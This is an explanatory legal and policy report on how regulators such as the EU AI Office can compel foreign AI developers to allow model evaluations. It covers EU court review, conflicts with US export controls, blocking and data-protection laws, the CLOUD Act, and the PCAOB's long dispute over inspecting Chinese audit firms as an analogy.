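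Article 94 extends to developers the procedural rights that EU law gives sellers of ordinary products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, it must first give the developer at least ten working days to comment.

### Review by the EU courts

A developer from outside the EU has the same right as a European one to ask the General Court of the EU to annul a Commission decision. It must file within two months of being notified of the decision, plus ten days for distance. The court can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the power to take it, broke an important procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The developer can appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

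The court reviews only acts that bind the developer, so what a developer can challenge depends on how far the Commission has gone.

| Step | If the developer refuses | What the EU courts can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The AI Office may send a formal request | Nothing, because the dialogue is not binding |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission may send a second request or seek a fine | Annul a binding decision; their power over a "simple request" is uncertain |
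| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission may seek a fine | Annul the decision requesting access |
| Required measures (Article 93) | The Commission may seek a fine | Annul the measure if it is binding |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission may try to collect the money | Annul, reduce or increase the fine |

The courts have the most freedom when reviewing fines, where they can substitute their own judgment for the Commission's. They can also increase a fine, which gives developers some reason to be careful about what they challenge. The courts are more cautious with other decisions when the Commission has made a complex technical assessment. They check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion, but don't usually repeat the assessment. A developer that disputes an evaluation would probably do better to show that the test was unreliable than to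 offer a rival test with a better score.

A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision, so a developer that wants to withhold its weights in the meantime must apply for interim relief. It must show that its case has some merit and that, without relief, it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge then weighs the developer's interests against the public's. Financial loss rarely qualifies as irreparable, because a court can order compensation later.

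Theft of the weights is a stronger example of irreparable harm, since nobody can reliably recover every copy. But the developer would have to show that the Commission's access made theft sufficiently likely. The Commission would point to its duties of secrecy and the security protocols its experts must follow, so the developer would need evidence of weaknesses in those arrangements. The value of the weights alone would probably not persuade a judge.

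### Meta's challenge to a document demand

*Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20) shows how the courts have handled a similar dispute. In May 2020, during a competition investigation into Facebook, the Commission ordered the company's Irish subsidiary, now called Meta Platforms Ireland, to hand over internal documents that matched long lists of search terms. The subsidiary risked a penalty of €8 million a day if it refused. It objected that phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us" would capture many irrelevant documents, including private information about employees.

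The company sued and asked for interim relief, which the President of the General Court granted in part on 29 October 2020. He suspended the demand for documents that contained sensitive personal data and were unrelated to the company's business, until the two sides had a safer way to examine them. The company still had to hand over the rest.

The safer way was a virtual data room, a secure online space for examining documents. The company placed the sensitive documents there, and only a few members of the Commission's investigating team could enter. An equal number of the company's lawyers had to be present, in person or remotely. The officials selected the documents they considered relevant, and the lawyers could object before those documents went into the Commission's file. If the two sides still disagreed, the company could take the dispute to a director in the Commission's competition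 department.

In May 2023 the General Court dismissed Meta's whole lawsuit. It held that the Commission needed only reasonable grounds to suppose that a document might help it decide whether Meta had broken the law. The court examined the search terms that Meta had specifically criticised and presumed that the others were lawful. It also found that the data room adequately protected the sensitive personal data. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice.

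Much of this should apply to Article 91, which also limits the Commission to necessary information. An AI developer that challenges a long request as a whole will probably lose. It would do better to challenge particular questions and explain why each answer could not help the AI Office assess compliance. A data room would also suit internal messages about safety, which may mix relevant decisions with employees' private information.

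The precedent is less useful for access to a model, because officials can judge an email by reading it but have to run a model to learn what it can do. A comparable arrangement would keep the weights on the developer's hardware and let evaluators test them there while the developer's security staff watched for theft. However, staff who could see the tests could learn the questions. In Meta's case the lawyers watched the officials at work, whereas the AI Act's implementing regulation lets the Commission stop a developer from logging what evaluators do. A court would have to decide how much of that secrecy the evaluation needed.

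### The Commission as prosecutor and judge

Under the AI Act, the Commission chooses whom to investigate, evaluates the model, decides whether the developer broke the law and sets the fine. Companies have long complained about a similar arrangement in EU competition cases, arguing that officials who have spent years building a case are unlikely to judge it impartially. The complaint is stronger here because the Commission is also a political body, and its decisions about American developers affect its relations with Washington.

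A developer can take the case to independent judges. In *Menarini Diagnostics v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an administrative authority could impose a heavy competition fine, provided a court could fully review the decision. In *KME* and *Chalkor*, decided the same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's system of judicial review met the equivalent standard in EU law.

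That reply is convincing for fines, because the courts can change the amount and a developer that wins gets its money back. It is weaker for an order to withdraw a model or give evaluators access to it. The court can annul such an order but can't replace it with a better one, and it may defer to the Commission on the technical questions that matter most. Meta waited three years for its first judgment. A frontier model would probably be obsolete by then, and a developer that had obeyed a withdrawal order would have lost most of what it was trying to protect. The developer's best protection against these orders is interim relief, which the President of the General Court can grant within months, or within days in urgent cases.

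## When one country's law forbids what another demands

A demand from the European Commission can be valid under EU law but require something that American law forbids an American developer to do. Refusing an evaluation under the AI Act can cost the developer up to 3% of its turnover. Each wilful violation of American export law can cost up to $1 million, and the people responsible risk up to 20 years in prison. A developer facing both penalties would usually obey American law.

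The two laws conflict only if the developer can't satisfy both. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993), the US Supreme Court found no conflict where British law allowed what American law prohibited. On that reasoning, the White House's request to keep new models from AISI would not have excused a developer from a formal demand, because the developer was free to decline the request. A licence requirement like the one of June 2026 would give a developer a much stronger excuse.

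### Blocking laws

France passed its blocking law in 1968 to protect shipping companies from American investigators, and widened it in 1980. Article 1 bis forbids anyone to request, seek or hand over economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. The penalty is up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. Both a company that supplies evidence and an American lawyer who collects it in Paris can commit the offence.

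If the French developer Mistral AI voluntarily let an American institute test a model, nobody would be gathering evidence, so Article 1 bis should not apply. Article 1 might, because it forbids people and companies based in France from giving foreign authorities technical information that would harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Since 2022, companies have been able to ask SISSE, an economic-security office in the French economy ministry, whether the law covers a request.

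French prosecutors have rarely used the law. In the best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000 for seeking information about a French insurer for American litigation.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021) bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' permission, whether or not the data is sought as evidence. The authorities can fine a company up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious, and can close its business. Similar restrictions kept Chinese audit papers from American inspectors for years.

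The law does not define a "law-enforcement body". A regulator that can fine companies, such as the AI Office, probably counts as one, but a private laboratory probably doesn't. Other Chinese rules on exporting data might still prevent a company from sending data to a laboratory. Some of the AI Office's August requests went to companies in Asia, and any that keep their records in China may have needed permission to answer.

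Blocking laws matter less when anyone can download a model's weights. The American institute CAISI assessed two Chinese models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. An evaluator can run a downloaded model on its own computers, but still needs the developer's help to see training records or internal test results.

### Data protection

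Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, the EU recognises or enforces a foreign judgment or regulator's decision ordering a company to hand over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article does not rule out the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, therefore says in its guidelines on Article 48 that the company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and must also comply with the GDPR's rules on sending data outside the EU.

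Those rules allow transfers to countries whose protection the Commission considers adequate, including the UK. For other countries, a company normally needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses. It can also rely on a few narrow exceptions, such as the one for transfers necessary for a legal claim. The fine for a breach can reach 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. A European developer could therefore risk a larger fine by sending data unlawfully than by refusing an evaluation under the AI Act.

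Most test logs need not contain personal data, because evaluators can invent their prompts and remove their own names. Removing personal data from real users' conversations is harder. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so sending its weights abroad might count as a transfer of personal data if someone could extract people's details from the model.

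### Trade secrets and state secrets

A developer can normally disclose its own trade secrets to anyone. Trade-secret law is an obstacle when the information belongs to someone else, such as a chip supplier or a customer, or when an employee discloses it without the developer's consent. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence to federal, state or local officials, but it doesn't mention foreign ones. An Anthropic engineer who gave internal documents to the AI Office could not rely on that protection. Swiss law is stricter than most because it criminalizes revealing a business secret to a foreign authority or company.

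A developer needs the government's permission to share state secrets with a foreign evaluator. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and Anthropic could not give a European evaluator the classified parts of those results without that permission. China's secrecy law also lets the state decide what is secret, which makes it hard for a Chinese developer to know in advance what it may disclose.

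### American export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial technology that also has military uses. If a foreign national sees controlled technology or source code inside the United States, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Showing controlled source code to a British evaluator in San Francisco can therefore count as an export to the United Kingdom.

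In January 2025 BIS created category 4E091 for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that a company needed a licence to export these weights to any country, and that BIS would presume against granting one for countries outside a favoured list. BIS also claimed control over weights that foreign companies had trained on certain American-controlled equipment.

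BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce these rules. On 19 November 2026 it formally rescinded most of them, including category 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026) and the claim over foreign-trained weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

American export rules no longer have a category for model weights, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still tell a particular company that it needs a licence, as it told Anthropic in June. That order never appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, so a foreign evaluator can't tell from the published rules whether a developer is free to cooperate. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the customer that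 challenged the order dropped its case in early July. The legal questions remain open. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary category with technical thresholds, which would show developers which models concern the government.

Older rules cover documents and test logs. BIS controls some technology for developing "intrusion software". This could include exploit code from a cyber evaluation, but BIS exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The State Department controls "technical data" about weapons. If a model gave an evaluator unpublished details of a missile's guidance system, the transcript might need a licence even though the weights did not.

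The law is less clear about when foreigners may use a model over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to BIS's earlier advice that cloud computing is not an export. But the rule concerns access to chips, not models, and mainly restricts data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

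The rule could affect an institute in Singapore that wanted to run a developer's weights on its own hardware, because exports of advanced chips to Singapore now generally need a licence unless the buyer is American. The rule does not stop a European evaluator from querying an American model.

A new order can require a licence for access that was previously lawful without one. Anthropic says AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Three days after the release, the June order would have required a licence for AISI's foreign staff to continue. American auditors that employ foreigners can have the same problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that letting foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model could be a deemed export.

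### How an American court weighs the conflict

*Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) arose from the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa. Those injured sued the manufacturers, which the French state owned, and asked for documents kept in France. The manufacturers invoked the blocking law and also argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts in one country ask authorities in another to collect evidence.

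The US Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional. An American court can order a party under its jurisdiction to produce evidence even if producing it breaks a foreign law. But the court must first consider comity, the respect it owes to the foreign state's law and interests, using five factors the Supreme Court listed as relevant.

Suppose an American developer hires a Paris auditor under a contract that sends disputes to a federal court in San Francisco. The auditor reports that the model helps novices write malware, and the developer loses a large customer. The developer sues, claiming the tests were careless, and demands the logs, which contain the prompts, the model's answers and the testers' names. Only the auditor has them, because the developer had agreed not to record the tests. The auditor says French law forbids it to hand over the logs.

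| Factor | In this case | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the information to the lawsuit | The logs are the best evidence of how carefully the auditor worked | Developer |
| How specific the request is | It covers one series of tests on one model | Developer |
| Whether the information originated in the United States | The auditor wrote the prompts and kept the logs in France, but the model ran in California | Mostly the auditor |
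| Whether there is another way to get it | The court could use the Hague Convention | Auditor, unless this would take too long |
| Harm to each country's important interests | The United States wants a fair trial, while France wants to control evidence leaving its territory | Unclear unless the French government intervenes |

The court would probably order production but limit it. The testers' names add little, so the auditor could remove them, and the GDPR's exception for legal claims might cover any personal data that remained. The judge could restrict the prompts to the developer's outside lawyers and experts, so that its engineers couldn't train the next model on them. The judge could also allow time for a Hague request, which would make the transfer lawful in France. If the developer demanded the logs of every client's tests, the auditor would have a much stronger case against production,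 because most of the logs would be irrelevant and would reveal other companies' secrets.

US courts have often ordered parties to produce evidence despite such conflicts. They doubt that France will prosecute someone for obeying an American court, and they don't want foreign states to exempt their companies from American lawsuits by passing blocking laws. In *Richmark v Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a Chinese state company that had invoked China's secrecy laws, and a penalty of $10,000 a day for disobeying it. In *Finjan v Zscaler* (2019), a California court ordered a company to produce a British employee's emails despite the GDPR.

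Courts have refused to order disclosure when the evidence was available elsewhere or a foreign authority had a strong interest in secrecy. In 1995, the Texas Supreme Court protected Volkswagen's internal telephone directory under German privacy law, partly because the plaintiff could get the information elsewhere. In a 2010 case about payment-card fees, a New York federal court refused to order production of the European Commission's confidential charges against a card company after the Commission objected. The Commission would probably also object if an American plaintiff demanded its preliminary findings against OpenAI.

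A party that can't obey a court's disclosure order because foreign law forbids it may avoid the harshest penalty. In *Société Internationale v Rogers* (1958), the US Supreme Court held that a judge should not have dismissed a Swiss company's lawsuit for failing to produce bank records, because Swiss law barred the company from producing them and it had tried in good faith to get permission. An AI developer in a similar position should apply promptly for a licence to disclose the material and keep proof that it did.

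The *Aérospatiale* factors don't bind the EU courts. If the US government refused a licence for access that the Commission had ordered, the developer could argue in those courts that compliance was impossible and a fine would be disproportionate. The Commission might reply that the developer had chosen to sell in the EU and could withdraw the model if it couldn't meet the conditions. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

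### The CLOUD Act as a negotiated repair

In December 2013 a New York judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over account details stored in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016 that the warrant did not cover them. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

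The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce the data they control, wherever they store it. It also lets the US government make agreements with other countries under which each side's authorities can send orders directly to the other's providers. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024.

The Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to quash or modify an American order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country with a qualifying agreement. The court can grant the request only if it finds that disclosure would break that law, that the customer is foreign, and that the interests of justice favour granting it. The court must consider both countries' interests, the likely penalties and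 whether the investigators could get the data another way. If the other country has no such agreement, the provider can still make ordinary comity arguments.

The UK–US agreement covers serious crimes, which it defines as those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. British orders may not target Americans or people in the United States, and American orders may not target people in the UK. Within these limits, each government agrees to remove its own legal obstacles to disclosure. According to a Justice Department report to Congress, Britain sent American providers more than 20,000 requests in the agreement's first two years, while the United States sent British providers 63.

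This imbalance makes a similar agreement for model evaluations more plausible. Since most frontier developers are American, the United States would receive far more requests than it sent, but a comparable imbalance did not prevent the agreement with Britain. American companies wanted relief from conflicting laws, and AI developers might too. An agreement could name the approved evaluators, set security conditions and require each government to permit access that meets those conditions. It could also give developers a short deadline to raise a conflict in court.

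The existing Act would not support such an agreement. It covers data held by communications and cloud providers, and its orders concern particular people or accounts in criminal investigations. An evaluator suspects no one of a crime and wants to use a model for weeks. A copy of a frontier model's weights is also much more dangerous than a copy of an email, so the US government would probably insist on reviewing each evaluator's security.

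Congress would need to pass a law to create a full equivalent, but BIS could remove the export-control obstacle itself by exempting named foreign evaluators from any licence requirement. It did something similar for some of Anthropic's partners in June 2026. Such an exemption would allow a developer to cooperate but not require it to, and BIS could withdraw the exemption.

### Testing without a transfer

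Evaluators can sometimes avoid the conflict by working on the developer's premises, using its computers, and taking home only their conclusions. The weights, personal data and internal records then stay in the country. Weapons inspectors accept similar limits, known as managed access. But under the deemed-export rule, foreign evaluators may still need a licence for what they see, and their notes may contain controlled information.

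Working on site makes evaluators more dependent on the developer, which controls the building, the network and the timetable, and whose staff could see the test questions. Evaluators can protect some of their independence by bringing a separate computer for the questions and choosing the model version themselves. They also need enough time to repeat tests that give surprising results.

The developer could also run the evaluator's tests itself and return only the results. This avoids showing controlled technology to foreigners, provided the results don't reveal any. The French blocking law could still apply if a foreign regulator wanted the scores as evidence, because a score is technical information.

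The evaluator then has to trust that the developer tested the right model and did not alter the questions or the answers. Scores also leave out useful detail. If a model solves 80 of 200 hacking tasks, the evaluator can't tell whether it couldn't solve the other 120 or refused to try. A domestic auditor could check a random sample of the full transcripts, but the foreign evaluator would have to trust the auditor as well.

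Finally, a foreign institute can use staff whom the developer's government has cleared. Ordinary American export controls don't treat US citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, so the institute could hire them. Classified material would also require a security clearance. These employees could examine the full model, but they might not be allowed to tell the institute what they found. The developer's government would also gain influence over the institute, because it could refuse a clearance or revoke one after an unwelcome report. The institute should therefore agree in advance on a minimum finding that its staff can always report, such as whether the model exceeded a stated danger threshold.

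## What the US–China dispute over audit inspections shows

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), tried for more than 15 years to inspect accounting firms in China before it succeeded in 2022. American law required the firms to open their files, but Chinese law forbade it. China allowed the inspections only after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

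### The demand and the refusal

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, even if the firm is in Shanghai. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the work papers (the auditor's record of what it checked and the evidence it found) and question the staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets and oversees the PCAOB, can demand the same papers when it investigates a company for fraud.

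Section 106 of the Act requires foreign firms to produce their work papers when the SEC or the PCAOB asks for them, and makes a "willful refusal to comply" an offence against the securities laws. In 2022 the SEC said that more than 50 jurisdictions complied with the PCAOB's requirements and that only mainland China and Hong Kong did not.

China objected that work papers might contain state secrets and that foreign officials had no right to carry out inspections on its territory. A 2009 rule required work papers for overseas listings to stay in mainland China and gave Chinese regulators the main role in any on-site inspection. Since March 2020, Article 177 of China's Securities Law has barred foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence in China directly, and has barred anyone from sending documents about securities business out of the country without official permission. A Chinese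 auditor that obeyed the PCAOB therefore risked punishment at home.

### The SEC's case against the audit firms

The SEC tested these rules first. It was investigating suspected fraud at Chinese companies listed in the United States, and their auditors refused to hand over work papers. In May 2012 it began proceedings against Deloitte's Chinese affiliate. In December it brought a wider case against that firm and the Chinese affiliates of EY, KPMG, PwC and BDO, according to its later settlement order.

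The firms argued that a refusal was not "willful" if they were obeying their own country's law in good faith. Cameron Elliot, an SEC administrative law judge, rejected this argument in January 2014. He accepted the SEC's reading, under which a refusal could be willful without bad intent (Skadden, 2014). He was also unimpressed by the firms' good faith, saying they had shown "gall" by building large businesses on American listings while knowing that they might have to refuse a request.

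Elliot's decision, published by the SEC, barred the four largest firms from practising before the agency for six months and censured the BDO affiliate. The bar would have prevented the four firms from auditing US-listed companies. It would also have disrupted American multinationals, which relied on the same firms to audit their Chinese subsidiaries.

The bar never took effect. The firms' *RESPONDENTS' PETITION FOR REVIEW OF ALJ'S INITIAL DECISION* (2014) challenged the finding of wilful refusal, and the SEC agreed to review it. Meanwhile, the SEC was receiving more of the documents it wanted. In February 2015 the four firms settled. Each paid $500,000, admitted that it had failed to produce documents before 2012, and accepted set procedures for answering requests over the next four years, according to the Hong Kong law firm Charltons. They could go on auditing US-listed companies. Corporate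 Crime Reporter's *SEC Sanctions China Big Four Accounting Firms* quotes the SEC's enforcement director as saying the agency could restart the case if it stopped receiving documents.

The settlement helped the SEC investigate particular companies but did not let the PCAOB carry out routine inspections. In May 2013, the PCAOB had signed a memorandum with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's finance ministry, but that too covered only documents for investigations. IFLR's *What new US-China accounting MoU really means* called the memorandum a step in the right direction.

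The PCAOB complained that it could not get documents and testimony in time under the memorandum. The CSRC thought it had cooperated, and said in 2020 that it had given American authorities the work papers for 14 companies. These accounts can both be true, because the memorandum let Chinese officials decide what to send and when. A trial inspection of one mainland firm in 2016 and 2017 did not lead to regular access either.

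### The trading ban

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had apparently fabricated sales of about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million). Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents the PCAOB from inspecting or investigating audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC must identify the companies that use those firms. Under the original Act, a company that the SEC identified three years in a row could no longer trade on American exchanges or over the counter. The company could avoid the ban by switching to an auditor that the PCAOB could inspect.

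This was a much stronger threat than the one in the SEC's case. It was aimed at the listed companies, which were worth far more than their auditors. The SEC also could not settle, because the Act required a ban once a company had been on the list long enough.

In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Fifteen of those firms had recently audited 191 companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion.

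Congress shortened the period from three years to two in December 2022. If the PCAOB made a new determination in December 2026, a Chinese company that kept its auditor would go on the SEC's list after its 2027 annual report and again after its 2028 report, and the ban would follow.

### The 2022 agreement and the inspections

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations it examines. Its staff can see complete, unredacted work papers, although they may view but not copy some items, such as personal data. They can also interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on the audits. The protocol also lets the PCAOB pass what it learns to the SEC.

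The CSRC described the same agreement differently, saying that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews with auditors. Both descriptions can be accurate, provided the Chinese officials deliver the files without selecting or editing them. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the agreement a first step that her staff still had to test (PCAOB, 2022).

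The two sides tested the agreement in Hong Kong that autumn. The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff for nine weeks, according to its December *FACT SHEET* (2022). About ten Chinese officials joined them, according to *Exclusive-China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit* (2022), a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. The PCAOB examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. *PCAOB Announces Unprecedented Access* (2022) reports that the PCAOB chose them without consulting the Chinese authorities. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its determinations, which reset the countdown to the trading ban.

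In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits it examined and in three of the four PwC audits. A serious deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors found such deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they reviewed worldwide in 2022, and Williams said high rates were to be expected in a first inspection.

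The PCAOB found fault with seven of the eight audits it inspected. It picked those audits for their risks, so the result doesn't show how good Chinese auditing is in general. It is better evidence about access, because inspectors would probably not have found so many faulty audits if they had seen only harmless files.

In November 2023, the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms paid $7 million of this because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

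By September 2025, the inspections were in their fourth year. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said in a speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, that the inspections had produced critical findings at every firm. He also said that about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, most of them with auditors outside China. A company can avoid inspections in China by hiring an auditor elsewhere, but that auditor may still need help in China. In December 2025 the PCAOB penalised an American firm for failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China.

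The 2022 agreement came under more scrutiny in 2026. In February, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether they had "robust access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). MLex's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* reports that they would also look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October, PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as an effort to sustain the agreement.

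### Why China agreed

In a statement reprinted by Caproasia, Williams credited the trading ban, saying access was "only possible because of the leverage" Congress had created. The SEC's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) says compliance took "more than 15 years and an act of Congress". Both the PCAOB and the SEC had a reason to praise the law, because it strengthened them.

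The order of events supports them, however. The PCAOB had made much the same demand for years without success. In March 2022 the SEC began to identify companies under the Act. In April the CSRC proposed to drop the rule that gave Chinese regulators the main role in inspections, which GlobalCapital's *The week in review* said could allow more cooperation. The agreement followed in August. In its earlier, smaller case, the SEC likewise got its documents while the audit firms were facing a bar.

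But China's interests had also changed. The Luckin fraud had damaged the reputation of honest Chinese companies that wanted American capital. In 2022 lockdowns and a property crisis were slowing the economy, which made a mass delisting more damaging. Agreement had also become less risky. On 12 August, two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would put their future audits outside the PCAOB's authority.

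These explanations are hard to separate because China made some of the changes in response to the threat. The state-owned companies might well have stayed in New York if Congress had not acted. In August 2020 a senior CSRC official said that China had offered to let the PCAOB inspect the auditor of a state-owned company as a trial. The Senate had passed the Act unanimously that May, but it was not yet law. The trading ban was probably necessary, and being able to withdraw its most sensitive companies made it easier for China to give in. Nobody can test whether the ban alone would have been enough.

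If the threat of delisting was the main reason China allowed inspections, continued access depends on China still valuing American listings. Some American politicians now want to exclude Chinese companies for reasons other than audit access. In July 2026, Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to consider restricting companies linked to China's military, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026). If Chinese companies expect to lose their listings anyway, they and their government have less reason to support the inspections.

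No court or tribunal decided whether the PCAOB was entitled to inspect firms in China. Elliot ruled only on the firms' duties under American law. China was not a party to the case, which settled before any court reviewed his decision. The PCAOB now judges for itself whether its access is complete. It must consider at least once a year whether to make a new determination, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. Auditors can challenge particular demands in American courts. *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* (Perera, 2026) reports that three accountants based in Southeast Asia sued in November 2026 over orders to travel to Washington at their own expense. Such a case could limit the PCAOB's powers, but it couldn't oblige China to admit inspectors.

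### Leverage over AI developers

The trading ban exerted pressure through companies that already depended on American investors. Botic put the American share of the world's stock market value at nearly half, so Chinese companies that left the American market could not easily replace those investors, although many had a second listing in Hong Kong.

The EU has similar leverage over American developers that already earn money there, and the AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the market. A European version of the 2020 Act would go further by excluding a developer's models whenever the developer's government prevented an evaluation, as the US government did for 18 days in June 2026. The developer would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington for a licence.

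Excluding developers from its market would hurt the EU more than delisting Chinese companies would have hurt the United States. American investors could have bought other shares. Most frontier developers are American, so an American ban on foreign evaluations could force the EU to exclude most of the best models at once, including those that European companies use to defend their networks. Washington could also retaliate. These risks would make the EU's threat less credible, and a developer might reasonably expect the Commission to back down.

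A developer can also keep a new model out of a market more easily than a listed company can leave an exchange, because a company that delists has to deal with thousands of existing shareholders. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Excluding that model from Europe would have cost Anthropic nothing there, so any leverage would have had to come from products it was already selling to Europeans, such as Fable 5. The 2020 Act avoids a similar problem by banning all of a company's shares, regardless of which of its audits the PCAOB could not inspect. A European law that punished a developer's whole business for one missing evaluation would be easier to attack in court as disproportionate.

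### What an inspector needs to see

Inspectors can judge a completed audit by reading its work papers, but evaluators have to run tests to assess an AI model. The 2022 protocol's compromise, which let inspectors view personal data without copying it, would therefore help with access to a developer's internal records but not with testing the model.

The PCAOB also inspects the auditors, not the companies they audit. A European regulator could similarly inspect an American AI auditor by choosing a few of its past examinations, reading the complete test records and interviewing the staff, while the weights stayed with the developer. This would be less intrusive than a new evaluation and might be easier for Washington to accept, although export controls might still cover some of the test records. The regulator would learn whether the auditor had done its work properly, but not about dangers that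 nobody had tested for.

PCAOB inspectors could check what they read against written auditing standards, so both sides knew in advance what a good audit required. AI evaluators have no equivalent standards, so a developer could give a foreign regulator every file it asked for and still dispute the regulator's conclusion.

Access itself is easier to define. The PCAOB's Rule 6100 set out in advance what the board would look for, including whether it could choose freely which audits to inspect and get timely access to documents. An AI regulator could publish a similar list covering the choice of model version, the removal of safety filters, and interviews with staff. The developer and its government would then know what they had to permit, and the regulator would find it harder to add demands later.

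The timetable for AI developers would have to be much shorter. China admitted the inspectors 21 months after the trading ban became law, and old work papers were still useful evidence by then. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Mythos 5.1 by September, so even a one-year deadline would let a developer retire a model before the penalty applied.

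## Contracts and arbitration between developers and foreign evaluators

An evaluator without statutory powers needs a binding contract to force a developer to give access, because a developer's public promise rarely gives the evaluator a claim. In English law, someone who relied on a promise can sometimes use it as a defence but generally can't sue on it, as the Court of Appeal held in *Combe v Combe* (1951). California courts are more willing to allow such claims, and an evaluator that hired staff for a promised project might recover its costs if it could show that the promise was clear and that relying on it was reasonable.

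### From pledges to signed agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and examine its models and safety practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI then promised "editorial independence", as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes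 these steps as voluntary, and the accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

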